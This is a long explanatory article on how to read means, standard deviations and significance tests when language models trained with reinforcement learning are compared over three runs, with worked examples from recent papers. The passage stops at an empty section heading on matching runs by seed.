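# Comparing reinforcement-learned models on three runs: what a mean and standard deviation can support

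## What a three-run comparison measures

Laboratories often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, software checks the attempts, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Running the same procedure twice produces somewhat different models, so researchers tend to repeat it a few times and report the mean and standard deviation of the scores. In a typical result, model A scores 71.8 ± 0.7 on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) and model B scores 70.1 ± 0.4, with three runs each. The researchers then conclude that A is better, with accuracy 1.7 percentage points higher.

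That line leaves three things undefined. "Run" may mean a training run (one complete execution of a training recipe, ending in one set of model weights) or an evaluation run (one pass of a finished model over the benchmark). The ± may be a standard deviation, a standard error or half the width of a confidence interval, and these differ greatly in size. "A" may name one particular model or the training recipe (method, data and settings) that produced it.

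Some papers interpret results in this format carefully. *QLPO* (2026), which proposes a way to shorten a model's answers, reports accuracy of 68.7 ± 0.5 for the standard method and 69.0 ± 0.4 for its own, over three training runs each. It treats the difference as small relative to the variation between runs and bases its case for the method on answer length, which fell by 27%.

### How the training works

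The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls it the dominant algorithm among the baselines it evaluates, and nearly every training paper in this section either trains with GRPO or compares its method with it. One reason is that GRPO drops the second network that PPO, an older algorithm, needs to predict rewards. That network is typically as large as the model itself, so dropping it roughly halves the memory and compute, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026).

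*WinDOM* (Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the algorithm. For each training question, the model samples a group of answers, commonly eight or sixteen. A checker gives each answer a reward, in the simplest case 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The algorithm then computes each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each incorrect one about −0.6. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make answers with positive advantage more probable and the others less probable, and it limits the size of each update.

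When all eight answers in a group fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question at that step, as Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Beyond What You Sample*. If the model solves a question one time in twenty, the chance of at least one success among eight answers is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. The model therefore learns nothing from about two in three visits to that question, and chance determines which ones.

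### Where chance enters

That luck compounds over the course of training. *GCPO* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which each update changes the model, which then generates the answers used for the next update. Two runs that draw different answers early on will therefore learn from different material later.

Researchers repeat a training run by changing the seed, the number that starts a random-number generator. What a seed controls depends on the code, so "three seeds" is an incomplete description. In the WinDOM experiments, the seed determined which 8,000 training prompts the run used, their order, and the random draws used to sample training answers. In *MLToolBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied task order and answer sampling. In *DAGent* (2026), the seed affected data order and the starting values of LoRA weights, small matrices that training adds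 to a model and adjusts while leaving the original weights unchanged.

The first two of these teams started every run from the same checkpoint, the saved weights from an earlier stage of training. Yu and colleagues list this as a limitation because their standard deviation covers only the reinforcement-learning stage. Repeating the whole recipe, including the supervised stage, should produce at least as much spread and probably more.

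Testing also adds randomness. Most tests sample answers too, so the same model can solve a question in one pass and miss it in the next. Even greedy decoding, where the model always takes its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), often doesn't remove this variation, because processors keep a limited number of digits. As a result, (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c), and the order of addition depends on the type of processor, how many processors share the work and how many questions they process together.

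Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested fixed models with greedy decoding under twelve such configurations. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one answer, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another, so the two answers differed from that word on. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model at the common 16-bit precision (BF16), the standard deviation of accuracy across configurations was 9.15 points on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, and 1.04 points on MATH500, a set of 500. At 32-bit precision, the standard deviations were 0 and 0.12 points.

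The effect does not always appear. Li Chen and colleagues tested one checkpoint three times on different processors of the same type, and it got 278 out of 510 right each time. Their model answers with a single mouse click, which takes a few dozen tokens, while the reasoning model could write up to 32,768, so rounding had far fewer chances to change the outcome.

Models behind a company's API add another unknown, since the customer doesn't control how they are run. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reports sending a provider the same request fifty times with a fixed seed. The first three replies contained three different programs.

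The last source of chance is the choice of questions, which is easy to overlook because the experiment involves no random draw of them. The benchmark has 500 questions, but its makers could have written or picked 500 others of the same kind. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this "data noise" from "prediction noise", the variation in one model's answers to the same question. Plainer names are question noise and answer noise. Wang also counts the effect of training seeds as prediction noise. When comparing recipes, it helps to treat that effect separately as training noise, the variation in score between models trained with the same recipe.

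### The arithmetic on three scores

Yu and colleagues report the individual scores behind their averages. They trained a model three times to use diagnostic tools in machine-learning work, and the resulting models succeeded in 69.2%, 68.0% and 68.8% of attempts.

The **mean** is 206.0 / 3 = 68.67, and the scores differ from it by +0.53, −0.67 and +0.13. The squares of these differences add up to 0.747. Dividing that sum by the number of runs minus one and taking the square root gives the **sample standard deviation**, s = √(0.747 / 2) = 0.61, which measures how far single runs scatter. The divisor is two because the mean was calculated from the same three scores, which on average lie closer to it than to the true mean. Some widely used software divides by the number of runs by default, which would give 0.50 here.

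The standard deviation of three runs, s, is a poor estimate of σ, the true standard deviation over infinitely many runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), for example, an s of 4.4 points was compatible with a σ anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

The **standard error** measures the uncertainty of the mean. For independent runs, it is s divided by the square root of the number of runs, which here is 0.61 / √3 = 0.35. A **confidence interval** uses the standard error to give a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. With three runs, the 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 4.30 standard errors, so 68.67 ± 1.52, or 67.1 to 70.2. With very many runs, the multiplier would be 1.96. It is larger here because the spread is estimated from only three scores. The 4.30 comes from Student's t distribution and assumes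 that scores roughly follow a bell curve.

Model A scored 71.8 ± 0.7. If 0.7 is the standard deviation of the three runs, the 95% interval is ± 1.7. If it is the standard error, the interval is ± 3.0. If 0.7 is already the half-width of the 95% interval, the standard deviation is less than 0.3. When a paper doesn't say which it used, the width of the interval is uncertain by a factor of four.

### Three designs behind one line

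Suppose a laboratory trains model A three times and tests each resulting model three times, with sampled answers. The scores below are invented.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run 1 | 72.1 | 73.0 | 72.4 | 72.5 |
| Training run 2 | 70.5 | 71.6 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| Training run 3 | 72.2 | 71.3 | 71.9 | 71.8 |

The laboratory could report any of three results as "mean ± standard deviation over three runs", depending on how much of this grid it ran.

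| Design | Printed result | Noise in the ± |
|---|---|---|
| Three training runs, each tested once (first column) | 71.6 ± 1.0 | Training noise and the full answer noise of a single test |
| One checkpoint tested three times (first row) | 72.5 ± 0.5 | Answer noise only |
| Three training runs, each tested three times and averaged (last column) | 71.8 ± 0.7 | Training noise and what averaging leaves of the answer noise |

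Testing one checkpoint repeatedly gives the smallest deviation here because it leaves out the largest source of variation, the differences between training runs. In WinDOM, the extreme case, repeated tests of the best checkpoint would give ± 0.0, while three training runs differed by 0.4 to 0.9 points from lowest to highest, depending on the benchmark. Because the test was repeatable, Li Chen and colleagues could attribute all of that spread to training.

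Jang and colleagues tested each checkpoint in five runs, with eight answers per question, and report scores such as 72.08 ± 0.52 for a GRPO model on MATH500. The deviation measures how much one checkpoint's score varies between test runs, but it doesn't show what a second training run would score. The paper also found that its method raised the average score of both models in each of three pairs. That pattern across models is evidence for the method, but the deviations don't strengthen it.

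Yu and colleagues used two designs and labelled both. Their main results come from one checkpoint with ten attempts per task, and they warn that these attempts are "not independent RL training runs". A later table repeats the training with three seeds, again with ten attempts per task. The headline success rate of 69.2% is the best of the three, half a point above the three-seed mean. That difference hardly matters when the baseline is at 47.9%, though it would have mattered a good deal if the baseline had been at 68%.

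When each training run is tested several times, the scores should be averaged within each run before the standard error is computed. For the grid, this leaves three numbers and gives a standard error of 0.40. Treating the nine scores as nine independent runs gives 0.25, which is too small for a claim about the recipe, because testing a model again gives no new information about how training varies. The POMDP study averaged first, combining three test episodes within each seed and then computing uncertainty over the ten seed-level results.

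None of these designs captures question noise if every run uses the same questions. Wang gives the example of a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another 52. If both models are deterministic, every repeat gives the same result and the standard deviation across repeats is zero. But across fresh draws of 100 questions, each score would still vary with a standard deviation of about 5, so the lead of 2 could easily vanish.

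The GCPO experiments show how large the omission can get. Yang and colleagues trained three times per method and scored each model by majority vote over sixteen answers per question. They report 79.47 ± 0.31 on their MATH500 split, against 78.33 ± 0.61 for the next-best method. The test part of that split held 50 questions, so the 1.14-point gap is a little over half of one question. Drawing a different 50 questions could shift a score near 79% by a standard error of up to √(0.795 × 0.205 / 50), or 5.7 points, about eighteen times the reported deviation of 0.31. Part of that shift would cancel in the gap, because both methods answer the same questions. Yang and colleagues state that their ± leaves out changes in the split, but the results table doesn't include this caveat.

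### Which claim the numbers can serve

Whether leaving out a source of noise is a fault depends on the claim. Someone choosing between two sets of released weights needs to know which checkpoint is better. Nobody is going to train either model again, so training noise is irrelevant and the right design is to test both checkpoints repeatedly. The same holds for a customer comparing two frontier models, the most capable ones available at the time, whose makers offer the finished systems but not the training recipes.

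A paper that proposes a training method nearly always claims that the method itself is better, so a reader who adopts it should expect a better model. Only repeated training runs can test that claim, and both sides of the comparison need them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from this kind of training, accepts a single seed for quantities whose variation one trial can bound, such as the speed-up from faster text generation. It does not accept one for a two-point gain in accuracy, arguing that variation between seeds dominates. A paper can shift from comparing checkpoints to comparing methods without stating anything false, if it tests two checkpoints carefully, finds a real difference between them, and credits the method.

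Either claim can also extend beyond the benchmark to new questions of the same kind. Most readers interpret it that way, since few people care about these particular 500 problems. Wang allows exceptions, such as a driving test with published questions or a specific open problem, where only the listed questions matter and one only has to measure answer noise. In all other cases, the uncertainty has to include question noise, which can be estimated from the question-by-question results but not from the variation between repeat runs on the same questions, however many there are.

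### Why three

Researchers use three runs because their compute is limited, and the number has no statistical justification. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) gives the usual reasoning that testing a model over many episodes takes much less compute than training it again, so most of its results rest on a single model. In the MLToolBench experiments, one reinforcement-learning run of 100 updates, at 163 seconds each, took about four and a half hours on eight Nvidia H200 data-centre processors. A paper compares several methods on several models and tasks, and each extra seed adds another run for every combination. The main GCPO table covers six training methods, two models and three tasks, which at three seeds makes 108 training runs, each allowed up to 48 hours on four processors.

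In *AgriManager*, Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used three seeds per method to train models to manage simulated farms. The paper calls its three-seed results on the held-out test suite confirmatory and results from a single seed exploratory.

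## Reading a standard deviation from three runs

Readers use the standard deviation to decide how far to trust the mean, but with three runs the standard deviation is the less reliable of the two. If a laboratory repeated a three-run experiment with the same recipe, the standard deviation could easily change from 0.7 to 0.3 or 1.2, even though σ, the true standard deviation, stayed the same.

### How far s strays from σ

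Suppose that three runs give scores x₁, x₂ and x₃, drawn from a bell curve. The sample standard deviation s is the square root of half the sum of their squared distances from their mean, so that sum is 2s². It also equals u² + v², where u = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃)/√6. For the tool-use scores in the previous section (69.2, 68.0 and 68.8), u² is 0.720 and v² is 0.027, which add up to the same 0.747 as before.

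The split makes u and v independent, each with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The sum of their squares, divided by σ², therefore follows the chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. Three runs leave two degrees of freedom because estimating the mean uses one.

With two degrees of freedom the probabilities have a simple form. Treat u/σ and v/σ as the coordinates of a dart on a board. The density at distance r from the centre is exp(−r²/2)/2π and a ring at that distance has circumference 2πr, so the chance of landing within distance R is the integral of r·exp(−r²/2) from 0 to R, or 1 − exp(−R²/2). Since u² + v² = 2s², s falls below kσ exactly when the dart lands within R = k√2 of the centre:

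P(s < kσ) = 1 − exp(−k²)

Setting k = ½ gives 22%, so s is less than half of σ in more than one in five three-run experiments. It is less than a quarter of σ in one in sixteen. Overestimates are rarer, and s exceeds 2σ only 1.8% of the time.

The average of s is 0.886σ, where 0.886 is √π/2, the area under the curve exp(−k²) for k ≥ 0. Dividing by n − 1 makes s² correct on average, but taking the square root makes the average of s smaller than σ. Dividing s by 0.886 would correct for this but hardly help, because s scatters around its average with a standard deviation of 0.46σ.

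The same distribution gives a confidence interval for σ. In 95% of experiments 2s²/σ² lies between 0.0506 and 7.38, so σ lies between 0.52s and 6.28s. This is the three-run case of the general formula in *Product and Process Comparisons*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For model A's 71.8 ± 0.7, the interval for σ runs from 0.36 to 4.4 points. It extends much further above 0.7 than below it because large deviations are infrequent and a short series tends to miss them. Measurement specialists have found that "a few measurements appear to be more precise than they really are" (NIST, *Statistical Techniques*, 2019).

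More runs help quickly at first:

| Runs | Average of s | Chance that s is under half of σ | 95% interval for σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.886σ | 22% | 0.52s to 6.28s |
| 5 | 0.940σ | 9% | 0.60s to 2.87s |
| 10 | 0.973σ | 1.3% | 0.69s to 1.83s |
| 20 | 0.987σ | under 0.1% | 0.76s to 1.46s |

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018), a tutorial written for an earlier generation of reinforcement learning, recommends at least 20 runs for a pilot study meant to estimate σ.

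### Ten models, three tests each

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested released models to see whether reported gains from reinforcement learning held up. The table below shows its results for the ten models with 1.5 billion parameters, which are DeepSeek's R1-Distill and nine models that other groups made by training it further. Each model answered the 500 questions of MATH500 three times. All three runs used the same checkpoint, so the standard deviations measure only answer noise. The last column is the half-width of the 95% interval for the mean, calculated from each model's own standard deviation.

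| Model | MATH500 score | 95% half-width from own s |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | 84.9 ± 0.3 | 0.7 |
| L1-Exact | 86.6 ± 0.8 | 2.0 |
| L1-Max | 84.7 ± 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 85.1 ± 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Open-RS2 | 84.1 ± 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Open-RS3 | 84.2 ± 1.1 | 2.7 |
| STILL-3 | 86.6 ± 1.9 | 4.7 |
| II-Thought | 86.6 ± 0.6 | 1.5 |
| FastCuRL | 87.9 ± 1.2 | 3.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 87.8 ± 1.0 | 2.5 |

Taken at face value, L1-Max is nineteen times as consistent as STILL-3. But ten models with exactly the same σ could produce this column. To estimate that common σ, average the squared deviations and take the square root. The squares add up to 9.04, so the pooled deviation is √(9.04/10) = 0.95 points. Each model contributes two degrees of freedom, which makes 20, and the 95% interval for σ narrows to between 0.73 and 1.37. (Averaging the deviations without squaring them gives 0.80, which is too low for the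 same reason that s is.)

If σ is 0.95 for all ten, the formula predicts that about 2.2 of the standard deviations will fall below 0.5σ, 6.3 below σ and 1.1 above 1.5σ. The actual counts are 3, 6 and 1.

NIST advises running the F-max test before pooling, which takes the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest. One question in 500 is worth 0.2 points, so for L1-Max's ± 0.1, two of its scores must have been equal and the third must have differed by a single question. Its s is then 0.115, and the ratio is (1.9/0.115)², or about 270. Ten sets of three scores with a common σ give a ratio at least that large about one time in ten, so the test doesn't rule out a common σ. With so few scores per model, though, it would also miss quite large differences in σ.

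STILL-3's standard deviation of 1.9 points, the largest, is suspect for another reason. If a model's answers to different questions are independent draws, answer noise is greatest when every question has the same chance of success. For a model scoring 86.6% on 500 questions, the maximum standard deviation from this noise is √(0.866 × 0.134/500), or 1.5 points. STILL-3's 1.9 is higher, so it overstates σ unless something besides the sampled answers changed between tests.

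With the pooled standard deviation, two three-run means need to differ by about 1.6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% level. The standard error of the difference is 0.95 × √(1/3 + 1/3) = 0.78, and the multiplier for 20 degrees of freedom is 2.09. The 0.8-point gap between Open-RS2 and R1-Distill is half the required difference, even though it is roughly three times the average of their own deviations. DeepScaleR's 2.9-point lead over R1-Distill exceeds the threshold. The 1.7-point leads of L1-Exact, STILL-3 and II-Thought barely exceed it, and they would fall short if the deviations were calculated by dividing by n, which the paper doesn't specify. The pooled deviation would then be 1.16 and the threshold 2.0 points.

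This analysis assumes that the ten models share one σ. They come from the same starting model, have the same size and score within four points of each other, so their answer noise should be similar. But further training can make a model answer more consistently. Hochlehnert and colleagues also tuned sampling settings separately for each model, and found that higher temperatures, which make sampling more random, raise both accuracy and instability. If σ does differ, a bar of 1.6 points is too high for models with a smaller σ and too low for those with a larger one.

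Pooling can mislead when one model's scores vary much more than the others'. In the same table, SimpleRL-Zoo, trained from a different 1.5-billion-parameter model, scored 12.0 ± 6.5 on MATH500. Independent answers at 12% accuracy would give a standard deviation of at most 1.5 points, so either something else varied between its three tests or its answers to different questions were not independent. Adding this model to the ten would raise the pooled standard deviation from 0.95 to 2.2 points.

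In the study, each model took the small competition benchmarks ten times. On AIME'24, the standard deviations of the same ten models range from 3.3 to 7.7 points. They are larger than on MATH500 because AIME'24 has only 30 questions, but the largest is only 2.3 times the smallest, compared with nineteen times on MATH500. With ten runs per model, s gives a fair idea of σ.

### Common misreadings

With three runs, mistaking the standard deviation for the standard error overstates the standard error by a factor of √3, or 1.73. An interval of one standard error on each side of the sample mean contains the true mean 58% of the time, and an interval of one standard deviation on each side contains it 77% of the time. A 95% interval takes 4.30 standard errors, or 2.48 standard deviations, on each side.

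Using the familiar multiplier of 1.96 is just as misleading. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) tested whether AI agents can improve a small language model by training it. The model scored 65.33% on mathematics at the start, and 58.67 ± 5.62 over three training seeds after the coding agent Claude Code had worked on it. If we treat the starting score as exact, an interval of 1.96 standard errors reaches only 65.03, so the agent appears to have damaged the model. The correct interval is 58.67 ± 13.96, which easily includes the starting score.

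**Dividing by n.** With three values, dividing by n instead of n − 1 multiplies the standard deviation by √(2/3), or 0.82. This happens by accident because the Python library NumPy divides by n by default, while pandas, another widely used library, divides by n − 1. For three runs, the NumPy figure averages only 0.72σ, and the 95% interval for the mean is ± 3.04 times that figure. Downey (2024), in *Which Standard Deviation?*, argues that the choice almost never matters, since it makes little difference in a large sample and a small one can't give a precise estimate either way. That argument is fair for estimating σ, but it is less reassuring when the printed figure goes into a test, because wrongly dividing by n always makes the result look more certain than it is.

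A paper can avoid an ambiguous ± by defining it in one sentence. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) specifies that each error bar shows the standard deviation over its training seeds and not a standard error. *DASH* (2026), which trains reasoning models with four seeds, gives the standard deviation formula with its divisor of three and distinguishes the four training seeds from the twelve answers sampled per question.

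Some papers use the gap between the best and worst run instead of the standard deviation, s. For three runs this gap is always between 1.73s and 2s, so it gives nearly the same information, but a reader who mistakes it for s will overestimate the spread by almost a factor of two. Readers can also use this relation to check individual scores. If three runs have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the best and worst were 1.2 to 1.4 points apart.

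A small standard deviation from three runs does not prove that training is stable. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained code-writing models with three filter settings for the training tests and three seeds per setting. For the 32-billion-parameter models, the standard deviations in accuracy were below 0.5 points, and the paper describes the variance as tight. But a single standard deviation of 0.5 from three runs is compatible with a σ of up to 3.1. Pooling the three settings gives six degrees of freedom and lowers that limit to 1.1, so together they support the paper's claim better than any one setting does.

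The paper also reports deviations of 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter models and links the difference to smaller models being more sensitive to initialisation. That may be right, but showing that one σ is larger than another takes a lot of data. Two recipes with the same σ give three-run deviations that differ by a factor of two or more 40% of the time. One deviation has to be at least 6.2 times the other to reject equality at the 5% level. Deviations of ± 0.4 for a new method and ± 0.9 for the baseline are therefore almost no evidence of which is more stable.

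*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) has better support for its overall conclusion. It trained language models with three seeds and measured the gap between the best and worst seed on a learning score from 0 to 1, separately for each grammatical phenomenon and training condition. It calls the results stable overall but notes larger gaps on a few phenomena, including one where the gap averaged 0.177. Three seeds provide little evidence about any single phenomenon, but the overall conclusion draws on many sets of three.

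Many papers average several benchmarks into one headline score. If each of twelve benchmarks has a standard deviation of 1.0 point and their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average is 1/√12, or about 0.29 points. It rises to about 0.74 if the correlation between benchmarks is 0.5, and stays near 1.0 if a training run that is good on one benchmark is good on all of them.

The reduction applies to claims about the average, not to claims about one benchmark, and a reader can't calculate it from the individual deviations without knowing the correlation. *DASH* therefore does not derive a deviation for its three-benchmark average from the separate figures. The right procedure is to average the benchmarks within each training run and then compute s from the run averages. That s still comes from three or four values, so it is as erratic as any other.

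### What three runs cannot show

Everything so far assumes that the noise follows a bell curve. This is usually reasonable for answer noise, since a score adds up hundreds of separate answers. Training noise may not follow one, because chance differences early in training compound, and this is almost impossible to check with only three scores.

Kurtosis, the standard measure of how often extreme values occur, is the average fourth power of the distances from the mean divided by the square of the average squared distance. For any three values that are not all equal, it is exactly 1.5, so it reveals nothing about the distribution they came from. Skew, a longer tail on one side, is also hard to detect from three scores. Any three unevenly spaced scores look skewed, and symmetric distributions often produce uneven spacing.

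With only three runs, it is also easy to miss that scores fall into two clusters. A recipe might end near 70% in half of its runs and near 76% in the other half, depending on whether the model learns some useful behavior early. On average, in a quarter of three-run experiments, all three runs land in the same cluster, and the paper reports a small deviation around 70 or 76. In the rest, it reports a mean near 72 or 74, which no run is likely to score, and a deviation of about 3.5. Neither result suggests two clusters. Colas and colleagues had 42 runs of one older algorithm, on a simulated running robot, before its histogram appeared to have two peaks.

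Rare failures matter most in practice. Suppose that a training run collapses with probability q. Three runs all avoid the collapse with probability (1 − q)³:

| Failure rate per training run | Chance that three runs show no failure |
|---|---|
| 5% | 86% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 20% | 51% |
| 50% | 12.5% |

The same formula also gives an upper limit on the failure rate after three clean runs. The largest failure rate q that would still produce three clean runs 5% of the time solves (1 − q)³ = 0.05, which gives q = 63%. Three successes in a row are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a recipe that fails more often than it works. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 29 clean runs.

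Missing a failure distorts the mean and standard deviation too. If one run in ten ends 30 points lower than the rest, the recipe's true mean is 3 points below its usual score and σ is at least 9 points. Most three-run experiments would miss the failure and could report ± 0.7. The interval for σ doesn't account for this, because it assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and the failures violate that assumption. *What Broke & Why* rules out stability claims from a single seed, and adding two more seeds does little to justify them.

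The limit on failure rates applies to any property that comes out the same in every run. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* trained a model three times to reason in Greek, and all of the reasoning was in Greek each time (1.00, 1.00 and 1.00). Here s is zero, so the usual formula would give an absurd interval from zero to zero. The figures are good evidence about the three models, because each produced many answers. For the training recipe, they amount to only three successes, so a sizeable share of training runs could still drift into another language. The paper also describes reasoning length as stable, at 132, 148 and 152 words. The standard deviation of those lengths is 10.6 words, with an interval for σ from 5.5 to 67.

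### Why resampling three scores does not help

The bootstrap is a popular way to get a confidence interval without assuming a bell curve. It draws new samples from the observed values with replacement, computes the mean of each sample, and uses the spread of those means to estimate the uncertainty. This works well with hundreds of questions or prompts, which is why *What Broke & Why* can accept a speed measurement from a single seed.

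Three values give 3³ = 27 possible draws, but order doesn't affect the mean, so only ten are distinct. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) gives the general count as "2n − 1 choose n". For the scores 68.0, 68.8 and 69.2, the lowest possible mean is 68.0, from drawing the lowest score three times, and the highest is 69.2. Each has probability 1/27, or 3.7%. A 95% interval cuts off 2.5% at each end, which is less than 3.7%, so it runs from the lowest score to the highest.

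The same happens with any three different scores. The "95%" interval is the observed range, and more resamples cannot widen it. The range misses the true mean whenever all three scores fall on the same side of it. For a symmetric distribution, this has probability 2 × (½)³, or 25%, so the interval covers the true mean 75% of the time. In this example it is 1.2 points wide, while the t interval in the previous section, from 67.1 to 70.2, is about 3 points wide.

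The bootstrap standard error is also too small, by the same factor of 0.82 that comes from dividing by n. Comparing two recipes with three runs each has the same problem, despite the six scores, because the shortfall depends on the size of each group. *How Many Random Seeds?* advises against bootstrap tests with fewer than 20 runs, and *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* suggests that for the very smallest samples it may be better to assume a family of distributions than to resample. The t interval does this by assuming a bell curve, which three runs can't confirm, but it allows for the uncertainty in s.

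### What the deviation does support

The standard deviation of three runs (s) gives a rough estimate of the true standard deviation (σ). If scores are bell-shaped, an s of 0.7 points makes a σ of 10 very unlikely, and an s of 5 makes a σ of 1 very unlikely. This is often enough to tell whether a claimed gap of 15 points needs closer statistical analysis.

A large standard deviation s is more informative than a small one because σ is unlikely to be less than about half of s but may be as much as six times s. On the code benchmark in *ParetoRSI-Gym*, the models trained by the agent Codex scored 63.86 ± 6.88, so σ is probably at least 3.6 points. The starting model scored 65.03, and with that much noise the three runs can't show whether Codex's training helped or hurt.

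In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, which undermined five conclusions already in the draft. The paper now treats accuracy differences between single runs at this scale as noise. Even if σ were at its lower limit of 2.3 points, two single runs of the same recipe would differ by more than 6 points about one time in twenty.

A small-sample deviation is most useful as part of a pooled estimate. Suppose a paper reports three training runs for each of six methods, all using the same model and benchmark. Pooling the six deviations gives 12 degrees of freedom. The 95% interval for σ narrows to between 0.72 and 1.65 times the pooled deviation, and the 95% interval for each mean becomes ±1.26 times that deviation instead of ±2.48s. A reader can calculate these intervals from the printed table in a minute if the methods plausibly share a σ and the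 paper states its divisor.

Standard deviations from different benchmarks should not be pooled, since the tests differ in length and difficulty. Each set of runs should also count only once. *ParetoRSI-Gym* lists two checkpoints for every agent, the final one and the one that scored best on a proxy test, and for Codex the two rows are identical on all five benchmarks. Pooling both rows would double the degrees of freedom without adding any training runs.

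## Testing a gap between two three-run averages

The gap between two averages is usually more uncertain than either average alone, because both contribute noise. Model A leads model B by 1.7 points (71.8 ± 0.7 against 70.1 ± 0.4, mean ± standard deviation over three training runs each). The standard error of that lead is √(0.7²/3 + 0.4²/3) = 0.47 points, so the lead is 3.65 standard errors. That would be conclusive with hundreds of runs, but with three runs per model, the standard deviations used to calculate the standard error could each be off by a factor of two, and a test has to allow for that.

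### Two versions of the t-test

The ratio of the gap to its standard error is called t. A t-test turns it into a p-value, the probability that two recipes with the same true mean would produce a t at least this far from zero in either direction. By convention, researchers call a gap significant when p is below 0.05. Two recipes with no true difference will still show a significant gap one time in twenty. In their 2018 tutorial, Colas and colleagues compared five runs of an algorithm with five more runs of the same algorithm and got p = 0.031.

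Welch's t-test lets each recipe have its own σ. It uses Student's t distribution with a number of degrees of freedom that depends on the two deviations. For three runs each, the general formula reduces to

ν = 2(s_A² + s_B²)² / (s_A⁴ + s_B⁴)

This gives 4 when the deviations are equal and falls towards 2 as one becomes much larger than the other. For A and B it gives 2 × 0.65² / (0.2401 + 0.0256) = 3.18. The 95% multiplier at 3.18 degrees of freedom is 3.08, so the interval for the gap is 1.7 ± 1.43, or 0.3 to 3.1 points, and p is about 0.03.

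The older version assumes that both recipes share one σ and estimates it with the pooled deviation, √((0.49 + 0.16)/2) = 0.57. Because both recipes have the same number of runs, t is the same as before, but with three runs each there are always 4 degrees of freedom. The multiplier falls to 2.78, the interval narrows to 0.4–3.0 points, and p is 0.02.

With three runs per model, the pooled test gives p below 0.05 only if the gap exceeds 2.78 × √(2/3) = 2.27 pooled deviations. A's lead is 2.98 pooled deviations. Under Welch's test, the threshold is 2.27 when the two deviations are equal and approaches 3.51 when one is far larger than the other. If a paper lists three runs for each of six methods and all six plausibly share a σ, pooling all six deviations lowers the threshold to 1.78.

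Opinions differ on which version of the t-test to use. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared six tests in simulations and recommend Welch's, because it generally gave fewer false positives than the others and detected true gaps about as often. De Winter (2013), in *Using the Student's t-test with extremely small sample sizes*, studied samples of five or fewer and found no objection in principle to a t-test with as few as two observations, but found that Welch's version tends to lose power, which is the probability of detecting a true gap. Adusah and Brooks (2011), in *Type I Error Inflation of the Separate-Variances Welch t test*, report that Welch's test can also give too many false positives when samples are very small, especially when one group is much smaller than the other, as when a new method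 with three runs is compared with a baseline with twenty.

With three runs per method, pooling the variances is reasonable when both methods start from the same model and are evaluated on the same benchmark. Welch's test is safer when one method is known to be unstable. Researchers have to choose the test before seeing the results, because running both and reporting the smaller p-value raises the chance of a false positive above 5%.

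Neither version is fully reliable when scores don't follow a bell curve. In simulations by Colas and colleagues, the false-positive rate of both tests rose to about 10% when one distribution was skewed, whatever the number of runs. They suggest testing at the 1% level when in doubt, which raises the three-run threshold from 2.27 to 3.76 pooled deviations.

### What the bars in a chart show

Many readers skip the test and check whether the error bars overlap. How well this works depends on what the bars represent. For three runs each and equal deviations, the p-values when two bars just touch are:

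| Bars | p when they just touch |
|---|---|
| ± one standard error | 0.23 |
| ± one standard deviation | 0.07 |
| 95% interval for each mean | 0.004 |

When bars of one standard deviation just fail to overlap, the gap therefore narrowly misses the usual significance threshold. But if one of the standard deviations is close to zero, p can be as high as 0.23 under Welch's test. Bars that show 95% intervals, by contrast, can overlap a good deal even when the gap is significant.

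### Permutation tests run out of arrangements

A permutation test does not assume that scores follow a bell curve. If the two recipes are equivalent, the labels "A" and "B" on the six scores are arbitrary, so the researcher computes the gap for every possible relabelling and counts how many gaps are at least as large as the real one.

A permutation test can split six scores into two groups of three in only 20 ways. Even if every A score beats every B score, the mirror-image split gives an equally large gap, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10, whether A leads by 2 points or 50. The Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks, has the same limit. In simulations by Colas and colleagues, it never detected a difference with three runs each, however large the true gap.

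Some software reports p-values below this limit. One shortcut replaces the six scores with their ranks and runs an ordinary t-test on them. Complete separation then gives p = 0.02, although equivalent recipes separate completely 10% of the time. De Winter also found that this shortcut's false-positive rates deviate from 5%. An exact two-sided permutation test of three runs against three cannot give a p-value below 0.10, so a paper that reports one has made an error.

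With three runs per model, a significant result therefore always depends on an assumption about how the noise is distributed, and three runs are too few to check that assumption.

### Matching runs by seed

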